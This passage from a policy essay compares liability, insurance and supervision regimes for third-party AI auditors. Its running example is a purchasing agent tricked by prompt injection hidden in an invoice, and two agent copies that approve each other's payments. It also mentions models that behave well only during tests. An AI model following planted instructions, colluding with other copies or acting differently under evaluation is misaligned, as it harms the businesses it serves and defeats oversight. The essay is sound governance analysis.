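All four systems are worth more than the harm they are expected to do. An auditor that knew each system's risk would charge accordingly, and all four would reach the market. Here only the most dangerous one does. The other three would have been worth $21 million more than their expected harm, and that value is lost.

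The chain of departures depends on the most dangerous systems also being the most valuable to their developers. This is plausible in securities fraud, where dishonest companies have the most to gain from a clean report. It is also plausible in AI, because an agent that can run a business without supervision is worth more than one that drafts emails and can do more damage. But if the dangerous systems were mostly careless products with small profits, the same fees would drive the dangerous systems out first.

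When developers leave, the effect on customers depends on whether the law requires audits. If it doesn't, the developer of system A can sell it without one, and customers lose the auditor's opinion. Customers can't buy A at all if audits are compulsory.

Hamdani also recognises that liability can reduce adverse selection, because it gives gatekeepers a reason to monitor their clients. Suppose a $1 million test could reveal each system's risk. An auditor that used it could charge each developer for the expected harm of its own system plus $1 million, and all four would stay. The auditor would also attract safe clients from competitors that charged the average. No such test exists for a novel hazard, so adverse selection is most likely to be serious for the hazards that auditors are least able to detect.

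### Narrower reports and different paperwork

An auditor can also reduce its liability without making any system safer. According to Tuch (2017), in *The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability*, a well-recognised flaw of such liability is that gatekeepers may try harder to escape it than to prevent their clients' wrongdoing.

British accountants responded to the threat of liability to lenders by disclaiming it. In 2002 a Scottish court allowed the Royal Bank of Scotland to pursue a negligence claim against Bannerman Johnstone Maclay, the auditor of a company to which it had lent money. The judge gave weight to the auditor's failure to disclaim responsibility to the bank. In January 2003, the professional body for accountants in England and Wales recommended adding a paragraph to audit reports stating that the auditor accepts no responsibility to anyone but the company and its shareholders as a body.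 The paragraph became standard, and it made claims by lenders harder without requiring anyone to audit more carefully.

A legislature that introduced strict liability could void such disclaimers. Auditors would then have a reason to promise less. Accountants already recognise that a broader task can bring broader liability. *Auditors face liability risk in longer going concern reviews* (Healey and Smith, 2026) describes clients asking auditors to look further ahead when they judge whether a company will survive. In some circumstances, agreeing could give the auditor duties to third parties.

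Forecasting how an AI system will behave is similarly risky. *Advancing AI Audits for Enhanced AI Governance* points out that a system that continues learning may answer the same input differently after the audit. A cautious auditor would limit its report to one version of the system on one date.

An auditor could go further and offer no conclusion. METR, for example, could publish its measurements of how well a model works alone and leave readers to decide whether the model is safe. METR would then be acting purely as an evaluator, and a claimant would find it harder to identify an approval that had caused a loss. The public would still get the measurements, but many readers would struggle to interpret them without METR's judgment.

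Strict liability would also change auditors' paperwork. In a negligence case, an auditor relies on its records to defend itself, so it has a reason to document every standard step, including useless ones. Ramakrishnan makes a related point about developers in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*. A company's lawyers can tell its managers that good testing may protect them in court under negligence. They lose that argument under strict liability, and lawyers and compliance staff may lose influence over decisions.

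An auditor under strict liability would still need records, but for different purposes. It would want proof of which version it tested and exactly what it claimed, because a court would use these to decide whether the audit covered the harm. It would also want a record of anything the developer withheld, in case the two later disputed how to share the damages. Such records could be shorter than pages of routine checks and more useful to readers, especially if the auditor published them.

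### Refusals and exit

Auditors can also be more selective about clients. Susan Shu found in 2000 that American accounting firms were more likely to resign when a client's legal risk increased. Refusing a client does little good if the developer finds another auditor, and the auditor with the fewest assets has the least to lose from damages.

Even without strict liability, negligence law could give auditors a reason to refuse approval. The law professor Gabriel Weil has argued that negligence cannot deal with AI behaviour that current science can neither predict nor prevent, because a court cannot identify a precaution that the defendant failed to take. Ramakrishnan disagrees, citing *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), in which Pennsylvania's highest court held that a drug company can be negligent simply by selling a drug that is too harmful for anyone to use. By similar reasoning, a court might find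 it negligent to certify a system that no existing method could assess.

*Advancing AI Audits* warns that heavy responsibility could leave very few people willing to conduct audits. Three of its six authors worked at Deloitte Touche Tohmatsu, which sells audits, so their employer stood to benefit from lighter liability. The warning is still credible because, as the paper explains, hardly anyone has all the knowledge an AI audit requires, which spans auditing, the client's industry, computing, machine learning, ethics and law.

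Nonprofit evaluators would be among the first to reconsider auditing. A commercial auditor can add expected damages to its fee, but METR, a nonprofit, takes no payment for its risk assessments. It would have to persuade donors to pay for harm caused by other organisations' products, or stop giving opinions that could make it liable.

Lawsuits can also force an auditor out of business. Laventhol & Horwath, one of the largest American accounting firms, went bankrupt in 1990 while facing numerous claims over its work. Larger firms could take over its clients. The market for auditing advanced AI is much smaller, and OpenAI named only four assessors for the first phase of its embedded assessments. If one or two experienced organisations left the market, some systems could have no competent auditor.

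An auditor close to bankruptcy might become less careful. Ramakrishnan describes this danger for developers. A developer that expects one claim to take everything it owns has little more to lose from causing a second disaster, so it may gamble on a risky project that could earn enough to save it. An auditor in the same position might accept doubtful clients that other auditors had refused.

### What insurance would cover

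An AI auditor would normally rely on professional indemnity insurance, which Americans call errors-and-omissions cover. It pays when someone successfully sues over the auditor's professional work, up to a limit and subject to exclusions. Policies vary, but several common terms fit strict liability badly:

- Some policies cover only a "negligent act, error or omission". An auditor that had made no mistake could be liable without being insured. Policies that cover civil liability in general are safer.
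- Many exclude bodily injury. Ordinary business liability policies cover injury but often exclude professional services, so a patient's claim over a certified medical system could fall between the two.
- Most pay for claims made while the policy is in force, whenever the audit took place. If an insurer refuses to renew, the auditor can lose its cover for audits it finished years earlier.

Insurers have also been excluding AI from their policies. Verisk, which drafts standard wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in business liability policies from January 2026. The insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a much broader exclusion, which applies to claims arising from almost any use, development or deployment of AI. It was written for several kinds of cover, including errors and omissions. An AI auditor with that exclusion in its policy would have little protection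 for its main business.

Munich Re and Armilla, which works with insurers at Lloyd's of London, sell specialist insurance for AI failures. These products are mainly for companies that build or use AI, and some of the insurers do their own assessments of the systems. An auditor still needs cover for its own mistakes and, under strict liability, for hazards it missed even though it made no mistake.

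An auditor that loses its insurance can be forced to stop working even if no court has found it liable. The EU's AI Act generally requires private notified bodies to be insured, so they could lose the right to certify AI systems if insurers withdrew. Elsewhere, clients might refuse to hire an uninsured auditor. An auditor that continued without insurance would risk only its own assets, which would weaken the deterrence strict liability was meant to provide.

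American engineering firms had this problem in the mid-1980s, when insurers largely stopped covering pollution. The firms were cleaning up toxic waste sites under the federal Superfund programme, and faced potentially enormous claims over waste that other companies had dumped. In 1986 Congress exempted them from strict liability under federal law but left them liable for negligence. It also allowed the Environmental Protection Agency to reimburse them for many negligence claims if they could not buy insurance at a fair price. AI auditors also deal with hazards created by others, but their approval can help bring a hazard to market, whereas the engineers were removing one that already existed.

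### Whether an auditor would rather not know

Ramakrishnan argues that liability can discourage AI developers from investigating the dangers of their own models, because an investigation can produce evidence that a model caused an injury or that its developer knew of the danger. Evidence that the developer knew could lead to punitive damages. This especially worries him because society depends on developers to discover risks that nobody yet understands well.

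He considers strict liability a partial fix at best. Juries would probably still award more against a developer that had known of the danger. Evidence of causation would also hurt the developer more, because causation would be most of what a victim still had to prove. In his example, a developer chooses between offering a model through its own service, which can log how people use it, and letting anyone download it. If a criminal uses a downloaded copy in a cyberattack, the victims may be unable to show which model was involved. Strict liability and negligence therefore both give the developer a reason to choose the downloadable release, which is riskier, but under negligence the developer also has to worry that a court will find that choice careless.

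An auditor differs from a developer because it can often avoid liability by withholding approval when it finds a danger. Suppose a new test costs $100,000 and gives a worrying but unclear result for one system in ten. A fifth of those systems contain a hazard that will cause $500 million of harm, and none of the others do. An auditor that rejects every system with a worrying result loses a $500,000 fee each time, or $50,000 per audit on average. If the auditor can pay all damages, and a court would treat the worrying result as knowledge of the hazard, its expected costs per audit are:

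| What the auditor does | Liable whatever it knew | Liable only for what it knew |
|---|---|---|
| Does not run the test | $10 million | $0 |
| Runs it and rejects systems with worrying results | $0.15 million | $0.15 million |
| Runs it and approves them anyway | $10.1 million | $10.1 million |

An auditor liable only for what it knew saves the most money by not running the test, as Ramakrishnan's argument implies. Under strict liability, ignorance costs it $10 million, so it has a strong reason to run the test and act on the result. His argument therefore does not apply to a strictly liable auditor deciding whether to approve a system, provided a useful test exists and the auditor has enough money at stake.

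Under a negligence rule, an auditor that skips a test competent auditors routinely run will probably be liable, even if it didn't know about the hazard the test would have revealed. But if no other auditor runs the test, skipping it looks reasonable, while an auditor that runs it and misreads the result creates evidence against itself. Negligence can therefore discourage auditors from looking for novel hazards, much as a rule that made them liable only for hazards they actually knew about would.

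An experiment by the accounting researcher Andrew Reffett, published in 2010, suggests that this fear is realistic. Participants were more likely to hold auditors liable for missing a fraud if the auditors had identified and investigated the risk than if they had never noticed it. An AI auditor that tested two agents together, saw something odd and wrongly dismissed it might likewise do worse in court than one that had tested a single agent.

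Strict liability also gives the auditor a reason to keep looking for flaws in a system after approving it. If it finds one before anyone is hurt, a prompt warning can still reduce the damages it has to pay. Insurance may complicate this, because disclosing the flaw could raise the auditor's next premium. Hiding it could leave the auditor uninsured, since policies commonly exclude claims over problems the auditor knew about but did not disclose when it bought the cover.

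Ramakrishnan's argument also applies to auditors once harm has happened. If victims don't know which system harmed them, an auditor's investigation may supply the only evidence they are missing. Anthropic searched its old test records and told organisations about break-ins they had not noticed. A testing firm that had to pay for any such break-in, however careful it had been, would have a financial reason not to search. California's new law requires registered auditors to keep the evidence behind their results for at least ten years, which makes it harder to destroy damaging records. A legislature that wanted auditors to re-examine those records would have to require it separately.

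## Liability rules and other safeguards between strict liability and none

A legislature can make an auditor pay for some missed hazards but not others. To compare the options, suppose the auditor of the purchasing agent described earlier misses two flaws. The first leaves the agent open to a familiar kind of attack called prompt injection, so an instruction hidden in an invoice can trick it into paying a thief. Suppose a standard test exposes this flaw nine times out of ten. The second is the novel flaw that lets two copies of the agent approve each other's payments.

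### Five intermediate rules

The mildest option is negligence judged against a published standard. A public body lists the tests an audit must include, and the auditor pays if it skipped one that would probably have averted the loss. It owes nothing if it ran the invoice test properly and the loss happened anyway, and it owes nothing for losses caused by the paired agents until the public body adds a paired test to the standard. Courts no longer have to work out what competent auditors usually do, which is hard in such a new field. But auditors have little reason to go beyond the standard, and Brundage and colleagues warn that traditional standards take years to update while AI capabilities change within months.

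Courts could reduce that problem by treating the standard as a minimum. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a storm sank two barges towed by tugs that had no working radios and so missed the weather warnings. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time. Judge Learned Hand held the tugs' owner liable anyway, because a whole trade can be slow to adopt a sensible precaution. A court could reason the same way about testing two agents together, which would have cost little.

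Under strict liability with a cap tied to fees, the auditor pays for both flaws up to a limit. With John Coffee's cap of ten times fees, the auditor of the purchasing agent would owe at most $5 million. The cap makes liability for novel hazards affordable. If 2% of systems contained a hazard nobody could find, the auditor would expect to pay $100,000 per audit, a fifth of its fee. But the cap also leaves the auditor little incentive to search. If an equally common hazard could be found, extra work that raised the chance of finding it by 30 percentage points would save the auditor only $30,000.

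A cap based on fees also suits AI auditing badly because METR takes no payment for its risk assessments, so a cap of ten times its fee would be zero. A legislature would have to set a minimum cap, and then decide how much a nonprofit could afford.

Strict liability could instead apply only to hazards on an official list. The auditor would pay for harm from the invoice flaw even if it had tested carefully, but not for harm from the paired agents. If researchers have measured how often the standard test works, the auditor can estimate its expected cost in advance. With a 2% chance that the flaw is present, a 10% chance of missing it and a loss of $20 million, the expected cost is $40,000 per audit. The list should contain only hazards with a validated test. If the regulator added "models that behave well only during tests", auditors would have to pay for a danger they cannot reliably detect.

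A court would only need to check whether the hazard was on the list at the time of the audit, which is simpler than applying a development-risk defence. The parties could still argue about whether a new attack matched an old entry. The main drawback is that the first victims of each new hazard get nothing from the auditor. Auditors also benefit if a hazard stays off the list, and the regulator will probably ask them for advice because they know the tests best. A legislature could soften the rule by keeping ordinary negligence for unlisted hazards. The American compensation scheme for vaccine injuries has a comparable structure, in which only people whose injury is not on an official table have to prove that the vaccine caused it.

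Liability could also rise with the level of assurance the auditor sells. A legislature could attach negligence to the lowest of Brundage and colleagues' four levels, capped strict liability to the next and full strict liability to the highest, although Brundage and colleagues did not write the levels as liability rules. An auditor that overstated its level would then take on more liability than its work justified, so customers could trust the label more. This works well for facts a developer conceals, because an auditor at the highest level claims it can rule out serious deception, but poorly for novel hazards, because even an auditor with complete access may not think of testing two agents together. Full liability might also drive away the auditors best placed to learn about such hazards.

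The last option is to take away an auditor's licence after a system it approved causes serious harm. An early version of California's SB 813 included a rule like this. Victims receive nothing under such a rule, and the auditor's incentive to be careful depends on how much its licence is worth. An auditor expecting $50 million in future profits from its licence would behave much like one that could pay at most $50 million in damages.

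One accident is weak evidence that an auditor is bad. In the earlier comparison, a careful auditor missed a hazard in 0.2% of its audits and a hasty one in 0.8%. If each conducted 20 audits a year for ten years and every missed hazard caused serious harm, revoking licences after one accident would remove 33% of careful auditors and 80% of hasty ones. Waiting for a second accident would remove 6% of careful auditors and 48% of hasty ones. This is fairer to careful auditors, but it leaves hasty ones in business for longer, and a regulator could not reasonably wait for a second accident if the first was a catastrophe. Accidents caused by novel hazards are even weaker evidence, because careful and hasty auditors miss such hazards about equally often.

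| Rule | Invoice flaw, test skipped | Invoice flaw, test run properly | Paired agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence against a published standard | Auditor pays | Pays nothing | Pays nothing, unless the court looks beyond the standard |
| Strict liability capped at ten times fees | Pays up to $5 million | Pays up to $5 million | Pays up to $5 million |
| Strict liability for listed hazards | Pays | Pays | Pays nothing until the regulator lists the hazard |
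| Liability rising with assurance | Pays | Pays only at the higher levels | Pays only at the higher levels |
| Loss of licence after serious harm | Loses licence; victims get nothing | Loses licence; victims get nothing | Loses licence; victims get nothing |

### Making only the operator pay

Under the Paris Convention of 1960 and the Vienna Convention of 1963, the operator of a nuclear plant is liable for the damage from an accident even if it was careful, and nobody else is liable to the victims. Lawyers call this channelling. A company that made a faulty valve, or inspected the valve and passed it, owes the victims nothing. The operator can generally recover money from a supplier only if their contract expressly allows it. Operators must carry insurance or other financial security, and countries may cap the amount an operator owes.

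Victims therefore know whom to sue without having to find out which of many firms made the mistake. Insurers can put all the money they are willing to risk on a plant into one policy, instead of dividing it among dozens of suppliers. Suppliers are also more willing to sell. India's 2010 liability law let operators recover money from suppliers of defective equipment, and for years afterwards foreign reactor builders were reluctant to enter the market.

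If AI law followed this model, the developer would pay for both flaws in the purchasing agent and the auditor for neither. The Future of Life Institute's model bill, which makes only developers liable for catastrophic harm, comes close to this. Channelling deals well with novel hazards because compensation does not depend on whether an auditor could have found them. Its weakness is that it relies on the developer to make sure the auditor works carefully. A nuclear operator employs engineers who can check a supplier's valve, but a developer that needs an audit only to satisfy the law may accept a careless one.

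The nuclear arrangement also depends on the operator being strictly liable and insured. A legislature that exempted auditors but still required victims to prove the developer's negligence would copy only the part that protects suppliers.

### Insurers that certify and then pay

An insurer that inspects a machine before covering it loses money if the inspection is poor. The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company began working this way in 1866, when boiler explosions were common in American factories and steamboats. Such an insurer pays a covered claim even if its inspector did everything right. The insurance contract therefore has an effect similar to strict liability, without any new law.

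The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) is trying something similar for AI agents. Fortune (2025) reported that it launched in July 2025 with $15 million from investors, including Anthropic co-founder Ben Mann, to build insurance, audits and certification together. As Zeltser explains in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, AIUC writes the AIUC-1 standard, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance that certification makes available. Separate auditing firms, which AIUC accredits, collect the evidence and write the reports. AIUC repeats its technical tests every quarter between annual audits.

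ElevenLabs, which sells AI voice agents, says it was the first company with a policy based on this standard, after certification that involved more than 5,000 adversarial tests. Even if an agent had passed 5,000 tests without a failure, under the rule of three it could still fail in about six of every 10,000 similar conversations. The policy is valuable because it covers some of the risk that remains after testing, which can include novel hazards if the policy does not exclude them.

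Zeltser compares AIUC's position to that of the credit rating agencies. The vendor chooses its auditor and, because the standard does not define "AI agent", the vendor also decides which agent to certify. AIUC's founders reply that they have a reason to be strict, since AIUC would directly bear losses on certified agents. But FinTech Global's *ElevenLabs unveils first AI insurance for voice agents* quotes AIUC's chief executive, Rune Kvist, as saying that "leading insurers" offer cover to certified companies. The more of the risk those insurers carry, the less AIUC loses by certifying a bad agent.

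Insurance and auditor liability protect different people. Under insurance, a stranger injured by a certified agent must win a claim against the company that sold or used it before the insurer pays. If a policy covered only $50 million of a possible $500 million loss, the insurer would also have as little reason to pay for a thorough audit as an auditor with $50 million in assets.

Governments can widen the market for this kind of insurance. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* argues for requiring developers to carry liability insurance, so that insurers would risk their own capital on their assessments. Brundage and colleagues recommend that governments rule quickly on insurers' requests to exclude AI from ordinary policies, and that public purchasers insist on explicit cover for AI risks. Insurers, like auditors, have no experience of unprecedented hazards, and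 Brundage and colleagues expect insurance to help most with the everyday risks of using AI systems and less with the fundamentally uncertain risks of developing the most advanced models.

### What a shield for developers does to victims

Some proposals would reduce developers' liability in return for an audit. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) suggests that developers who choose certification by a government-authorised private body should be protected from tort claims over customers' misuse of their models. Ball was a fellow at Fathom, which sponsored SB 813. An early proposal by Fathom went further and offered certified companies an affirmative defence against tort claims for injury and property damage. Such a defence can defeat a claim even if the claimant proves every element of it.

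Weaker versions give the claimant more opportunity to argue that the developer is liable. According to Citizen Portal, a draft bill in Ohio would create a presumption in favour of developers who complete independent verification, but a claimant could rebut that presumption with evidence. California's new law only makes certain audits relevant to the outcome.

Suppose a criminal uses a certified model to attack a hospital's computers and has no money to pay for the damage. Under a full liability shield, the developer owes the hospital nothing, even if it ignored obvious warnings. The auditor may also owe nothing, because it was careful or because it had no duty of care to a hospital that never saw its report. The hospital then bears the whole loss, although both companies profited from the model.

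Supporters argue that there would be fewer victims in the first place. Under Fathom's *Independent Oversight Marketplace for AI*, certification would show that a company had met a "heightened standard of care", and a voluntary scheme needs some reward to attract companies. Whether victims gain depends on the quality of the audit. Suppose an uncertified system is expected to cause $4 million of harm and victims recover half of that in court:

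| | Expected harm | Victims recover | Victims bear |
|---|---|---|---|
| No certification | $4 million | $2 million | $2 million |
| Thorough audit and full shield | $1 million | $0 | $1 million |
| Shallow audit and full shield | $4 million | $0 | $4 million |

With the shield, victims as a group are better off if the audit is thorough, although anyone still injured gets nothing, but they bear twice the losses if it is shallow. The shield therefore makes audit quality matter more but gives the developer one less reason to care about it. It is hardest to justify for novel hazards, because certification does little to prevent them and the developer is often the only company that could pay for the harm.

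Brundage and colleagues take no general position on shielding developers from liability. They think the case for a shield is strongest when customers deliberately misuse a system in ways that even the best precautions could not plausibly prevent. They also think that granting a broad shield in exchange for a shallow audit by unqualified auditors would make almost everyone worse off. Their caution is notable because Ball and Fathom's Bri Treece were among the co-authors, although no co-author had to endorse every claim.

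Brundage and colleagues are more favourable to a safe harbour for auditors and safety researchers. Without one, a company might sue an auditor whose honest criticism lowered its share price, or suspend a researcher's account for testing its model. The safe harbour would protect people who test in good faith under disclosed rules, report problems responsibly and follow established best practices. Anyone claiming protection would have to show that they met these conditions, so a court could still examine a careless audit. Developers could offer much of this protection by contract before any law required it.

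They add that the protection must not create a "liability gap", in which neither the developer nor the auditor is liable for harm within the audit's scope. In the case of the paired agents, an auditor that had followed best practice might be protected. The wholesaler's $20 million claim would then succeed only if the developer had no shield of its own and the wholesaler could prove the claim.

### Regulatory markets

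*Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020), by Jack Clark of Anthropic and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield, proposes a more ambitious system. The government sets the outcomes it wants and licenses several private regulators, which may be companies or nonprofits. Each developer must buy regulatory services from one of them. The private regulators choose their own methods, from tests to complaint procedures, and compete for developers' business. They are not supposed to compete over how far they meet the government's goals, because the government checks the results.

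Fathom's model is also a market of licensed private bodies, but participation is voluntary. In October 2025, Axios' *Bill spotlight* reported that Fathom planned bills in several states offering certified companies protection from some liability. Fathom has since welcomed the Connecticut legislature's passage of a bill with a voluntary pilot scheme. Its position has shifted, however, and its *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* argues that participation should not be optional for catastrophic risks, such as cyberattacks and loss of control. For harm to people and property, Fathom still prefers a voluntary system that rewards participants with market advantage, legal clarity and access to insurance.

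A market based on outcomes has an advantage with some novel hazards, because a private regulator that missed the cause would still be accountable for the result, much as it would be under strict liability. For example, if the government limited the money that purchasing agents could lose to unauthorised payments, losses from paired agents would count towards that limit in the same way as losses from fake invoices.

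The advantage disappears when harm is rare and enormous. If ten developers operated for ten years without a catastrophe, that record would still be consistent with an annual risk of about 3% for each, by the rule of three. The government could not tell from it whether the private regulators were any good. *Regulatory Markets* (2023), the updated version of Hadfield and Clark's proposal, acknowledges that such markets will not work in all circumstances.

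Scholl sees a further weakness in Fathom's version. Hadfield and Clark would let a private regulator penalise a developer without ending their relationship. In Fathom's version, a certifier's main sanction is to refuse or withdraw approval, and it can lose the client by doing so.

### The pollution audits in Gujarat

A regulator can also take the choice of auditor away from the company. The best evidence for doing so comes from Gujarat, India, where the law already required many industrial plants to hire an auditor each year to measure their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment that the researchers ran with the state's pollution regulator on 473 plants in 2009 and 2010.

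For 240 of the plants, nothing changed. They chose their own auditors and, when they reported a payment, paid about 24,000 rupees on average. That was less than the estimated cost of taking the required samples, so some auditors had probably not taken them. The other 233 plants, picked at random, had a different system:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central pool paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
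- Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeated ones. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Under the old system, 29% of audit readings falsely showed pollution within the legal limit, often just below it. Auditors in the new system were 80% less likely to report such a false result. Firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported more accurately under the new one, so the improvement did not come merely from using better auditors. Average pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary), mainly at the dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties.

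The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so the experiment cannot show how much each one contributed. Other evidence from the study suggests that paying auditors for accuracy helped in its own right. Extra state inspections seem to have achieved less. *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (2013), the team's report for the study's funder, describes a separate part of the experiment that raised inspections from about two to four a year per plant. A preliminary analysis found no significant fall in pollution. Gujarat's regulator began requiring random assignment of auditors in 2015, according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, and its new guidelines also require checks on auditors' work.

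The Gujarat experiment improved audits without making auditors liable to anyone harmed by pollution. It is strong evidence that auditors report more truthfully when the company neither chooses nor pays them and somebody checks their work. It is much weaker evidence about novel hazards, because everyone involved knew what to measure and had instruments to measure it. A second AI auditor repeating the same tests on a single purchasing agent would miss the flaw in paired agents, as the first did.

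AI regulators could make the checks harder by planting faults. Duflo and colleagues cite a theoretical proposal by Rahman (2012), in which an employer secretly changes something and sees whether the employee reports it. AI researchers already do this in blind audits. With a developer's cooperation, a regulator could occasionally give an auditor an altered model and base part of the auditor's pay on what it found. That would reward auditors for searching more broadly instead of repeating known tests, but only for faults the regulator could imagine.

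Random assignment also requires a pool of competent auditors. Gujarat had 42 auditing firms in the first year of the experiment, while OpenAI's first phase had four assessors. Scholl objects that random assignment would destroy the competition that is supposed to make auditors improve their methods. Gujarat's accuracy bonus partly answers this objection because it let auditors earn more by being right, but it worked because the researchers could find out the right answer.

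### Publishing methods and supervising auditors

Langenbucher wants AI auditors to disclose more and governments to supervise them better. She proposes that auditors publish their general standards and testing methods, and that each audited company receive a short certificate or score that doesn't reveal how its system works. A bank's customers could then see what an auditor checks when it tests a lending model for discrimination, without seeing the model itself.

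Published methods would narrow the expectation gap and let auditors learn from one another. They could even help with a novel hazard. If the purchasing agent's auditor had published its method, a competitor might have noticed that the auditor always tested one agent alone. Langenbucher accepts that auditors would lose some of their methods' commercial value, and that early publication could turn immature methods into fixed standards. Developers might also train their models to pass a published test, though publishing the method without the exact questions would make that harder. Brundage and colleagues also want companies to promise not to train on auditors' questions without consent, and suggest that auditors plant identifiable data among the questions to detect cheating.

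To supervise AI auditors, Langenbucher would extend to them accreditation and independence rules like those for EU notified bodies. The PIP case is a warning about relying on such rules alone. Brundage and colleagues recommend a more active supervisor, modelled on the board that has overseen the auditors of American listed companies since the Enron scandal. This supervisor would be a nonprofit whose standards need government approval, and it could inspect auditors, fine them and withdraw their accreditation. One way to inspect an audit would be to have a second auditor repeat it with the same access. Inspections allow a regulator to discipline a careless auditor before anyone is hurt, which no rule based on damages can do.

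Langenbucher also wants companies to have better ways to receive an auditor's findings. Accountants can take concerns to an audit committee, ideally of independent directors, instead of only to the managers whose work they are criticising. She suggests similar committees for AI, or directors who can explain technical findings to the rest of the board. Citigroup has given this work to its technology committee, while Lockheed Martin has divided it among three committees. Langenbucher concedes that people who are both independent and knowledgeable about AI are hard to find. Such a committee would be most useful when an auditor has seen something strange, such as one agent treating another's message as an approval, but has not yet shown that it is dangerous.
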